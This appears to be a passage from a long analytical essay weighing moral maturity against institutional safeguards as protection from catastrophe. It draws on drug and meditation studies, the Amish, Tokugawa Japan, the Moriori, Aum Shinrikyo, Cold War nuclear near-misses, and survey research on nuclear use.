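### Drugs that might improve morals

When Persson and Savulescu proposed moral bioenhancement, their most promising evidence concerned the hormone oxytocin. In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005), Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, then let them entrust money to a stranger, who could return some of it or keep it all. Of the 29 men given oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo.

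Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 677 men in *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust*. One of them, the economist Ernst Fehr, had also worked on the original experiment. Oxytocin did not increase trust overall. Even if it had, more trust would not always make a society safer, because a government that believed a dishonest rival would be in more danger.

Drugs that raise the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, have given more interesting results. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Molly Crockett and colleagues paired strangers and asked one person in each pair how much money they would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. People on a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. People given a single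 dose of the antidepressant citalopram gave up about 60 pence to spare themselves and 73 pence to spare the stranger.

People on citalopram cared more about preventing harm to anyone, including themselves. They valued the stranger's pain at 1.22 times their own, compared with 1.26 times for people on the placebo, so the drug didn't make them less self-centred. In an earlier experiment by Crockett's group, citalopram also made people less willing to punish greed at their own expense by rejecting unfair offers. A population on such a drug might commit less violence but also put up with more exploitation. The pain experiment had only 89 participants, and the history of oxytocin research is a reason to wait for a much larger trial.

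### From a small average to a rare catastrophe

In the better studies, training moves average behaviour by about 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. Civilization may be at risk from a few people who are very far from average, and no trial has enough participants to include them. Any calculation of how a small average shift might change their number is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a disposition to destroy civilization.

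Suppose that this disposition follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that one person in a million is past the point at which they would try. That threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If training moved everybody 0.2 standard deviations in the safer direction, the threshold would be 4.95 above the new average, and the number of would-be destroyers in a world of 8.2 billion people would drop from 8,200 to about 3,000. Psychologists call a shift of that size small, but it would reduce the number by about 63 percent because a bell curve thins out very quickly at its far end.

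The effect that ReSource reports as 0.20 would probably remove a little less, because that figure measures the average change against how much people's changes vary, and people's scores vary more than their changes do. Adjusting for this with the untrained group's scores gives a shift of about 0.16, which would remove about 55 percent.

Either figure is optimistic. The calculation assumes that everyone shifts equally, including people who would never enrol, and that the effect lasts. Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the average shift among those who train at 0.2 unless the effect fades, gives these results:

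| What happens | Change in the number of would-be destroyers |
|---|---|
| Everyone shifts equally and permanently | −63% |
| Half the effect fades | −39% |
| The disposition has a thicker tail than a bell curve (a logistic distribution) | −30% |
| Only one in ten of the would-be destroyers takes the training | −6% |
| Half of the people shift by 0.6 in the safer direction, and half by 0.2 in the other | +34% |

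In the last case the average person improves as much as before, but the danger grows because nearly all the people past the threshold come from the half who get worse. Poulin and colleagues' results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. If training increased the differences between people by 4 percent, that increase would be enough to cancel the benefit of the 0.2 shift.

The main limitation is that nearly everyone in these trials volunteered, and a person who despises humanity is unlikely to sign up for three months of cultivating gratitude. *Spreading positive change* (2023) suggests that meditation can also benefit people who never practise it, because those who do treat others better. A kinder teacher or neighbour might keep someone from becoming an attacker, much as cruelty creates one in Ćirković's example. But the trials described here tested only the people who trained,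 not those around them.

The illustration also treats generosity and destructiveness as opposite ends of one scale. Someone can give to charity and still belong to a sect that wants to end the world. Aggression is more relevant than generosity, and Kreplin and colleagues found that meditation had no reliable effect on it.

A more promising approach is to look for dangerous people and offer them training. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan tested this in Liberia (*Reducing Crime and Violence*, 2017). They approached 999 men in Monrovia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing, and randomly offered them eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. In the therapy, the men practised self-control and tried out a new way of life, for instance by dressing differently and visiting a bank. Crime and violence fell sharply for at least a year among men who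 received both, and these men were still committing less crime at a follow-up ten years later.

This is the best evidence here that training can change people who do serious harm. The training worked partly because the men were easy to find and had their own reasons to want a different life. Someone planning a single attack in secret would be much harder to identify and might not want to change.

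Under the assumptions used earlier to reconstruct Bostrom's estimate, even the full 63 percent cut in the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk of devastation by only about 7 to 15 percent. The few thousand who remained could still be more than enough to cause it.

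## Communities that limited technology by belief, and one that sought catastrophe

Experimenters train a few hundred people for a few months, but some communities have kept shared moral rules for generations. Their histories show what made restraint last or fail, though not how often it succeeds, because writers single these communities out for being unusual.

### How an Amish church decides about the telephone

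The Amish are a Christian group of Swiss origin, and more than 300,000 of them live in North America. They accept limits as part of following Jesus, but they consider few machines wrong in themselves. According to the historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, they mainly fear that technology lets people manage without one another. They therefore often let members use things they may not own. An Amish man may hire a driver but not buy a car, so he depends on somebody else whenever he wants to travel far.

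Each church district, of about 16 to 20 households, makes its own decisions. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules that covers technology among other things. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and anyone who wants a change has to argue for it. The bishop can delay a change but can't decide alone. Between reviews, a few members may try out a device that no rule covers. After some months or years, the church may gradually accept the device or ask them to give it up.

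Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, describes how promoters founded 14 telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, between 1898 and 1912 and told farmers that few business tools were more profitable. Some Amish families had telephones at home, but gossip on the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their service together. The church had concluded that people on the telephone miss the expressions, gestures and silences they would notice face to face. Telephones were still useful at times, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved theirs closer to their shops, and some still advertise that the best time to call is between 6:30 and 7:00 in the morning.

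Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reports that the Old Order Amish, the most conservative branch, remember the telephone as a principal cause of a 1910 split that took away a fifth of their members. Restraint lasted partly because people who disagreed could leave. Those who stay have strong reasons to comply. They promised to keep the rules when they chose baptism, and if they break them and won't repent, the church can expel them and other members will shun them.

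Mobile phones have been harder to control. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites without telephone lines, and after the 2009 recession more business owners argued that they couldn't compete without one. Some found ways around the rules. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a car's cigarette lighter. By 2014 many young people in the Lancaster settlement and a good number of their parents had mobile phones. A few districts elsewhere reached a compromise in which members replaced their mobiles with a cordless phone that uses the mobile network but can't send texts or go online.

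That year parents in Lancaster asked an Amish businessman to talk to their teenagers about smartphones. He said it would be easy to tell the teenagers to keep the Lord in their hearts and make good choices, but that people can't choose well consistently on their own. He objected to smartphones because they make choices private, so nobody else can help. The Amish take spiritual growth very seriously, yet he didn't expect it to protect a person without neighbours who could see what that person was doing and object. Much like Einstein and King, he combined the maturity claim with the safeguards claim.

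The Amish method would be hard to extend to dangerous technology. Districts can disagree about telephones without harming one another. Mobile phones are common around Shipshewana, Indiana, while members of the strictest group in upstate New York won't speak into any telephone and ask outsiders to call for them. But if one district could cause a catastrophe by adopting a device, every district would have to refuse it. There are nearly 2,200 districts, and even if each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of keeping a ban, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 11 percent.

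The Amish, who refuse to fight, also live under the protection of American police, courts and armed forces, which use technology that the Amish would not own. Humanity as a whole has no outside protector. And giving up the telephone did not leave the Amish weaker than an enemy, which is what governments fear will happen if they give up a weapon.

### Guns in a country at peace

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, described a country that had apparently abandoned a weapon. Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese guns in the 1540s, and armies soon used them in large numbers in Japan's civil wars. Perrin argued that the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years after 1637. In a passage quoted on a Nippon Foundation website, he offered this as an encouraging model for people trying to control nuclear weapons. *a giant step back* (1979),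 a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, expressed doubt that an oddity from a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove that people can control technology.

Historians of Japan raise a more basic objection, that the Japanese never gave up their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their research for English readers. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns, but his officials mostly looked for swords, because he wanted to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Surveys from the following centuries found guns all over the countryside, where villagers used them to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 there were 586 guns.

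Enomoto therefore asks instead why people who had guns so seldom turned them on one another. A large part of the reason was the power of the state. Once Hideyoshi had unified the country, courts could settle disputes between villages, and villagers no longer had to defend themselves against raiders. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, also punished private violence severely. In 1610 they threatened to wipe out any village whose people fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Some villages with hundreds of weapons kept the peace because they feared the government.

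But lords and villagers also restrained themselves, with an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Protesting peasants fired guns to signal to one another, and lords held back partly because they would have lost their legitimacy by shooting. The uprising of 1637–38, in which both sides used guns, was a rare exception. One lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

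Villages kept track of who held each gun and even judged people's character when deciding who could have one. In one recorded case, a man asked to keep his gun for another year, but the villagers decided that he had selfish tendencies and gave it to someone they trusted more. They were applying the maturity claim on a very small scale by letting only responsible people control something dangerous. The system weakened in the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became outlaws with illegal guns.

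The shoguns' control over the country and its isolation made this easier. They restricted gunmaking and held the regional lords' wives and heirs hostage in the capital. In the 1630s they cut most contact with foreigners, so for two centuries Japan had no foreign rival to keep up with. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers hurried to rearm. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes two historians who reject Perrin's account. Peter Lorge calls it "simply wrong", and Conrad Totman writes that guns went out of style "because war ended".

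Peace came before restraint in this case, and an unelected government imposed the peace with collective punishment. This supports the safeguards claim more than the maturity claim, although the informal understanding between lords and villagers shows that habits and expectations mattered too. The case also offers less hope for restraint with nuclear weapons than Perrin thought. A village that misjudged a man's character risked a shooting, while a similar mistake with nuclear weapons could destroy a country. There is also no government above the nuclear states that could impose restraint on them.

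### A people who would not break their law

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, about 770 kilometres south-east of mainland New Zealand. Davis and Solomon write in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia that after a period of fighting between tribes, a chief called Nunuku-whenua forbade killing and the eating of human flesh. Anyone who disobeyed would fall under his curse. In *Moriori*, a lecture to Quakers, the Moriori leader Māui Solomon (2020) explains that men could still settle a serious quarrel by fighting with wooden staffs, but they had to stop at the first graze or sign of blood.

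Moriori usually date this law to about 600 years ago. The encyclopedia also cites research that puts their arrival at about 1500, which would make the law younger. Either way, about 2,000 people lived by it for centuries. For most of that time they had no contact with anyone else, so they had never had to keep the law against an enemy who didn't share it.

In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the islands on a British ship. Te Tari Whakatau, the New Zealand government office for settling historical Māori and Moriori claims, says they went because the islands sounded attractive and because they believed the peaceful Moriori would offer little resistance. The newcomers arrived weak from the voyage, and the Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. Then the newcomers began to walk over the land and claim it.

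About 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki and debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight, and argued that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, urged everyone to obey Nunuku's law, which they regarded as a covenant with their gods. The council agreed not to fight and to offer peace. The invaders attacked the Moriori as they returned to their villages, killed about 300, roughly a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, from killing, disease and what they called *kongenge*, or despair. In 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

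That year the survivors petitioned the colonial governor for their freedom and their land. A magistrate proclaimed an end to their slavery in 1863. But in 1870 a land court judge gave great weight to conquest and none to Nunuku's law, and awarded more than 97 percent of the land to Māori claimants, most of whom had already gone back to the mainland.

This one case refutes the claim that moral restraint is enough to keep a society safe, whatever its neighbours do. Solomon quotes the historian Michael King, who wrote that non-violence works only against "an adversary who shares your conscience". The case doesn't prove that fighting would have saved the Moriori, because the invaders had guns and experience of war. Not everyone equates maturity with refusing to kill in self-defence, so a defender of the maturity claim could say that the younger men were just as mature as the elders. But that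 would mean a mature society needs people who are able and willing to fight, which is the outcome Schmookler's parable predicts for any tribe with an aggressive neighbour.

The council's decision also supports part of the maturity claim. Sceptics often doubt that people will keep a promise that puts them in danger, and the Moriori kept theirs when their lives were at stake. But they also faced the uncertainty behind the security dilemma, because they could not find out what their visitors intended until it was too late. People can change, however. Solomon points out that in the 1860s, about 30 years after the invasion, the invading tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, became strong supporters of two Māori prophets at Parihaka whose peace tradition resembled that of the Moriori.

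Many New Zealanders came to believe that the Moriori had died out, and school publications helped spread the idea. A television documentary in 1980 began a revival. In 2005 Moriori opened a new meeting place, Kōpinga Marae, which Solomon says they built above all to honour their ancestors' legacy of peace. According to National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*, the settlement they signed with the government in 2020 included an apology and 18 million New Zealand dollars, and took legal effect in February 2022. RNZ's *A commitment to non-violence 600 years strong* (2024) reports that the covenant still stands and that the World Future Council, an international foundation, has recognised it.

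Moriori still keep the covenant, but they can now defend themselves without violence because judges and police will enforce their rights. Their ancestors had no court to turn to. Solomon spent 25 years in courts and tribunals arguing for Moriori fishing rights. He says that there can be no lasting peace without truth and justice, and that his people will no longer accept being treated as a doormat on their own land.

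### A movement that killed people to save them

Aum Shinrikyo started in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with 15 followers. Its founder, Asahara Shōkō, taught that materialism and bad karma were driving the world toward catastrophe, and that Aum could prevent this if enough people became enlightened. This was a version of the maturity claim. On 20 March 1995, his followers released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

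The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, a scholarly profile that draws heavily on Ian Reader's work, traces how a teaching about salvation became a reason to kill. In 1988 Asahara, frustrated that too few followers were reaching enlightenment, began having them beaten to make them train harder. That autumn a man died during the exercises. Aum's leaders hid the death to protect the movement, and when one of those involved, Taguchi Shūji, decided to leave and expose it, Asahara had him killed.

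Asahara justified the murder with *poa*, a practice he took from Tibetan Buddhism, where it is meant to help the consciousness of a dying or dead person move on to a better rebirth. He said that Taguchi would have suffered in hell for ages if he had damaged Aum's mission, so killing him had saved him. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this a doctrine of "altruistic murder" in a passage from his 1999 book *Destroying the World to Save It* that Apologetics Index reproduces.

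The same reasoning could then justify killing almost anyone. Aum taught that everybody in the ordinary world was collecting bad karma and heading for hell, so being killed early by a spiritual superior would do them good. In November 1989 followers murdered a lawyer who was investigating the movement, along with his wife and baby son. After voters rejected all of Aum's candidates in the February 1990 election, Asahara announced that only his followers could be saved and that mass destruction would purify the world.

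Members of Aum Shinrikyo with scientific training began trying to make biological and chemical weapons. Their biological attacks failed, but in June 1994 they killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) investigated the weapons programme by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the movement. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project.

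Asahara's followers were mostly sincere. Many of the senior ones had degrees from elite universities and had given up careers and families to live in communes, fast and meditate. One of them, the doctor Nakagawa Tomomasa, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill the lawyer, because he took it as a sign of his spiritual progress. Members rose in the movement by showing devotion and enduring hardship, so the people closest to the weapons were among the most committed. Someone who had joined for money might have refused to commit murder, or sold the story to a newspaper. Nakagawa's sincerity and his concern for other people's salvation made him more dangerous, which fits Torres's warning that compassion can strengthen a destructive conviction.

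Most of Aum's roughly 10,000 members in Japan knew nothing about the weapons. A few dozen who did were enough, which fits Bostrom's point that the number of destroyers matters less than whether there are enough of them. The safeguards also failed. Aum won legal recognition as a religion on appeal in 1989 and paid for its weapons with tax-exempt money. In 1994 a group of lawyers told the police about Asahara's sermons on sarin, but the police didn't put Aum under surveillance.

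### Whether anyone can recognise maturity in time

A defender of the maturity claim will answer that Aum's members were not really mature. They despised outsiders, obeyed a single man and thought themselves above ordinary morality, which is the opposite of what spiritual traditions aim at. This description is fair, but if the only proof of their immaturity is that they killed people, the maturity claim becomes impossible to refute, because its defenders can say the same about anyone who causes a disaster. It would also be useless in practice, because a society that wants to entrust dangerous technology to mature people has to identify them beforehand.

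Asahara's appearance was misleading. Former disciples remembered him as dignified, composed and kind. The Dalai Lama received him politely, and Asahara used photographs of the meeting and an invented endorsement to win followers. According to the Cult Education Institute, which campaigns against such groups, two American scholars of religion flew to Japan at Aum's expense after the subway attack and suggested that the movement was innocent. Lifton interviewed former members and concluded that Asahara had been corrupt from the beginning but had also taught real religious practices successfully. He told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that it is "not always easy to tell a compassionate guru from a murderous one", partly, he thought, because intense spiritual experiences feel much the same whoever induces them.

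There were warning signs before 1995, though. A religious leader whom Asahara visited abroad was surprised to hear a week or two later that Asahara had reached final enlightenment, which usually takes close to a lifetime. Lifton notes that Asahara belonged to no established religious body and so answered to nobody. He had his followers beaten, and his aides kidnapped people who tried to leave. An outsider could have checked most of this without knowing anything about his inner life, by asking whether members could leave safely, whether anyone could overrule the leader, and what happened to critics.

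The defence therefore partly succeeds. Aum would have failed such a test by 1989, more than five years before the subway attack. The Amish would do better because members vote and people can decline baptism, although those who leave after baptism face shunning. The Moriori made their decision in an open debate. But these questions are about accountability, and Madison would have asked them about a government. Anyone who uses them to identify maturity is relying on the kind of checks recommended in the safeguards claim.

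Such a test would also accuse many harmless groups. Lifton says that thousands of new religions have appeared in Japan since the nineteenth century. Suppose one group in 2,000 is dangerous and the test is right 95 percent of the time. Of 2,000 groups, it would probably identify the dangerous one, but it would also flag about 100 harmless ones. Something similar happened after 1995, when Japanese journalists spent years looking for the "next Aum" and cast suspicion on many groups, none of which had shown violent tendencies.

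Misjudging someone does less harm when the penalty is small. The Japanese villagers who refused a man his gun may have been wrong about him, but he lost only the gun. They had also known him for a long time and didn't take orders from him. Asahara's disciples knew him well too, but they had promised to trust his judgement over their own. The screening of laboratory applicants that Bostrom discusses could work like the villagers' refusal, turning people away on a reasonable doubt. Such screening would not have stopped Aum, which built its own laboratories and staffed them with believers.

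## Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer

Since 1945 governments have had to control technologies far more dangerous than a village's guns. Conscience and safeguards both played a part in the best-documented cases, and the records are often good enough to compare what each contributed.

### Petrov and the false alarm

Early on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker near Moscow. Computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was right, but he told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he had never been certain and had put the odds at 50-50.

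Petrov's own reasons for doubting the warning were mostly technical, although people often credit his conscience. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) explains that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five, and that radar had not confirmed any. He also knew the warning system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. A kind officer without this knowledge would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

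Character mattered too. Petrov had instructions to rely on the computers, and he had to contradict the computers without being sure he was right. He thought that his colleagues would have raised the alarm because they were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that the country was lucky to have him on shift.

It is less clear whether Petrov prevented a war. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if he had confirmed the attack. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that alert. It went automatically to several higher command centres. If they had believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary command that only made a launch order possible, and would have decided to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's account is more convincing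 because it explains how the chain of command worked, and Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was low in it. On that account, he was one valuable safeguard among several. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and nobody knows how leaders in a state of fear would have reacted to a confirmed alarm.

### Arkhipov on the submarine

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships and aircraft hunted the Soviet submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, described the chase in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. Depth charges exploded beside the hull, most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men fainted in the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach the General Staff. He shouted that war might already have begun and ordered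 an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Then he consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft convinced Savitsky that he was under attack, and he called for a dive and the torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. Ketov said the order never reached the torpedo officer, but Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes that officer passing it on.

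Arkhipov could have settled the matter, but in his only known public account, a talk in 1997, he didn't describe his own role. He said the captain could have dived on instinct and, believing he was at war, used his weapons. He also complained that the journalist who had revealed the incident was helping to defame Soviet commanders.

In both versions Arkhipov kept a cool head, but the outcome also depended heavily on rank and luck. The National Interest's *Exposed* says that the captain and the political officer could normally have approved a launch together, but Arkhipov happened to be aboard and was entitled to a say. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway gave him time to intervene. Savitsky also deserves some credit for listening.

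American ships used practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface, but this safeguard added to the danger because each one felt to the men inside B-59 like a sledgehammer striking a metal barrel. The Soviet navy had also sent exhausted crews to sea with nuclear torpedoes, which the National Security Archive (2012) calls reckless. Arkhipov's composure made up for poor decisions by both navies. This supports the modest version of the maturity claim, that calm and self-doubt lower the risk, but it is also a reason not to put a captain in that position.

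### One scientist leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he describes his shock in March 1944 when its director, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of 1944 it was evident that Germany had given up its bomb project, and on Christmas Eve Rotblat sailed for Britain, less than seven months before the Manhattan Project tested its first bomb. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

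Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany didn't leave. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb. His example was unlikely to change minds, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to explain why he was leaving.

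Rotblat's departure shows how little one person's refusal can do when an organisation can carry on without him. Launching a weapon from a submarine requires particular people to cooperate, but a project with thousands of staff doesn't. Forty years later, Rotblat said he couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their morals once fighting starts. He concluded that the main task was to prevent such situations.

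He had more influence through the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped to found in 1957 and which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together in private. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits such contacts with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still maintained that defending one's country against missiles was plainly moral. Western scientists had been arguing to their Soviet colleagues that such defences would drive the other side to build more missiles, and Kosygin's government accepted strict limits in the 1972 treaty. The cost of the defences and doubts about whether they would work also influenced the decision, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Pugwash. Moral concern brought many of the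 scientists to the meetings, but they offered governments mainly technical arguments.

### The case for a nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against a country that had none. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this. She believes that revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using such weapons is wrong, which doesn't depend on weighing the consequences. She says a taboo has "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness" (quoted in Lawfare).

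One of her cases is the Korean War. As *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) summarises it, many of President Eisenhower's officials thought atomic weapons could halt the Chinese counteroffensive, but he held back because he worried about the reaction at home and abroad. His administration seriously considered using them, so the taboo was far from absolute then. The case also shows that a norm can restrain a leader who doesn't share it, provided he thinks the public does.

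Leaders may instead avoid using nuclear weapons because they fear that the enemy's allies would retaliate or that other states would follow the precedent, or because they see no target worth a nuclear bomb. Since 2010, researchers have tried to separate these motives by describing an imaginary war to people and varying one detail at a time.

### What people approve in surveys

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans about striking a laboratory where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. (This is the political scientist Scott Sagan, not Carl Sagan.) When nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles were half as likely to succeed, about 51 percent did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mostly to have a practical objection, that it would set a precedent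 that might one day lead another country to use such weapons against the United States or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then set up a choice like the one Truman faced. In July 2015 they told a representative sample of Americans that Iran had attacked a US warship and that Congress had declared war. The president could continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later comment by the two researchers, gives the main results:

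- 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion.
- 67 percent of a separate group preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number.

The difference of 11 percentage points roughly measures the objection to nuclear weapons themselves, since the two strikes differed in no other way. It is much too small to count as a taboo. The objection to killing civilians was also weak. About 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike that killed two million people, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Many supporters had a moral reason, which was retribution. A large majority of those who favoured nuclear use said that the Iranian people bore some of the blame because they had not overthrown their government.

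The answers depended heavily on the alternatives offered. When another group could also choose a diplomatic deal, 41 percent took it and 40 percent still wanted the nuclear strike, War on the Rocks reports. So perhaps a quarter of the original supporters would have preferred a different way out of the war.

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), ran similar experiments in four countries and found Israelis the most willing, the British the least, and the French and Americans in between. In each country, a majority or near-majority would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than a conventional one, though support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes four experiments in the United States and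 India in which people were as willing to support a nuclear strike by an ally as one by their own government. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine.

Most answers therefore depended on usefulness, but moral arguments could still change some of them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found that support fell when they reminded people of the rules against targeting civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear explosion's effects also reduced support, as did the risk of retaliation. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* adds that people in their experiments were more willing to support a strike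 chosen by the president than to choose one themselves.

### Whether officials listen to the public

A hawkish public matters only if it influences the people who advise on a launch. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, tested this on British members of parliament and on government employees in policy jobs in both countries. The participants imagined themselves as national security adviser after an Iranian chemical attack had killed 4,700 of their country's troops and 6,100 local civilians. Some read that 81 percent of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81 percent opposed it. The table gives the share who said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike:

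| Group | Number surveyed | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 420 | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 406 | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 103 | 19% | 35% |

The result for parliamentarians fell just short of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. Opinion mattered less in a scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons.

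Public opinion can restrain officials, as Tannenwald argued, but it can also push them toward a strike. A third of the American employees would have advised one even against the public's wishes. But these were mostly ordinary officials, and Smetana and colleagues cite earlier research in which political elites strongly resisted nuclear use even when it offered major military advantages. The surveys don't explain why real leaders have held back for eight decades, though they do show that this restraint doesn't depend on the public finding nuclear use unthinkable.

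New weapons may further test people's objections to nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin point out that people can object to nuclear weapons in themselves or to the number of civilians they kill. A small, accurate warhead aimed at a remote base would weaken only the second objection.

### Locks that work whatever the soldier is like

In the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe, sometimes with a single American sentry on guard. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 were alarmed, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for these weapons. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held higher up the chain of command. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If the torpedo on B-59 had needed a code from Moscow, Savitsky probably couldn't have armed it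 in anger, because he couldn't reach Moscow.

The code locks on nuclear weapons protect against a rogue officer, a thief or a panicking captain without making any of them a better person. But people have to want the locks and use them properly. The US Navy did not use them on its missile submarines throughout the Cold War because it feared they might block a legitimate order. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the codes on its land-based missiles to eight zeros, a claim the Air Force denies. The locks also can't stop a president who has the authority to order a strike. Because they move the decision up to the leader, the leader's character matters more.

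### How safety systems caused alarms

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined whether the American record with nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually fail, or the more hopeful view of the researchers who studied aircraft carriers. He found many failures that the military had kept quiet, although the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to favour the hopeful view.

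One false alarm happened two nights before the crisis on B-59. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He fired at it and sounded the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

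A precaution could also create a new way for war to start. In the 1960s American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that a crew could see whether the Soviets had destroyed the base if commanders lost contact with it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. Scott Sagan argued that if it had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane meant to check on it, as they would in a Soviet attack.

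He also found that the organisations learned slowly, because officers had reasons to hide mistakes and blame individuals. More honest officers would have helped, which supports the maturity claim. But well-meaning people had added the alarm and the patrol to make the country safer. None of the incidents led to an explosion, and other checks usually caught the error, so the incidents don't show that safeguards are useless.

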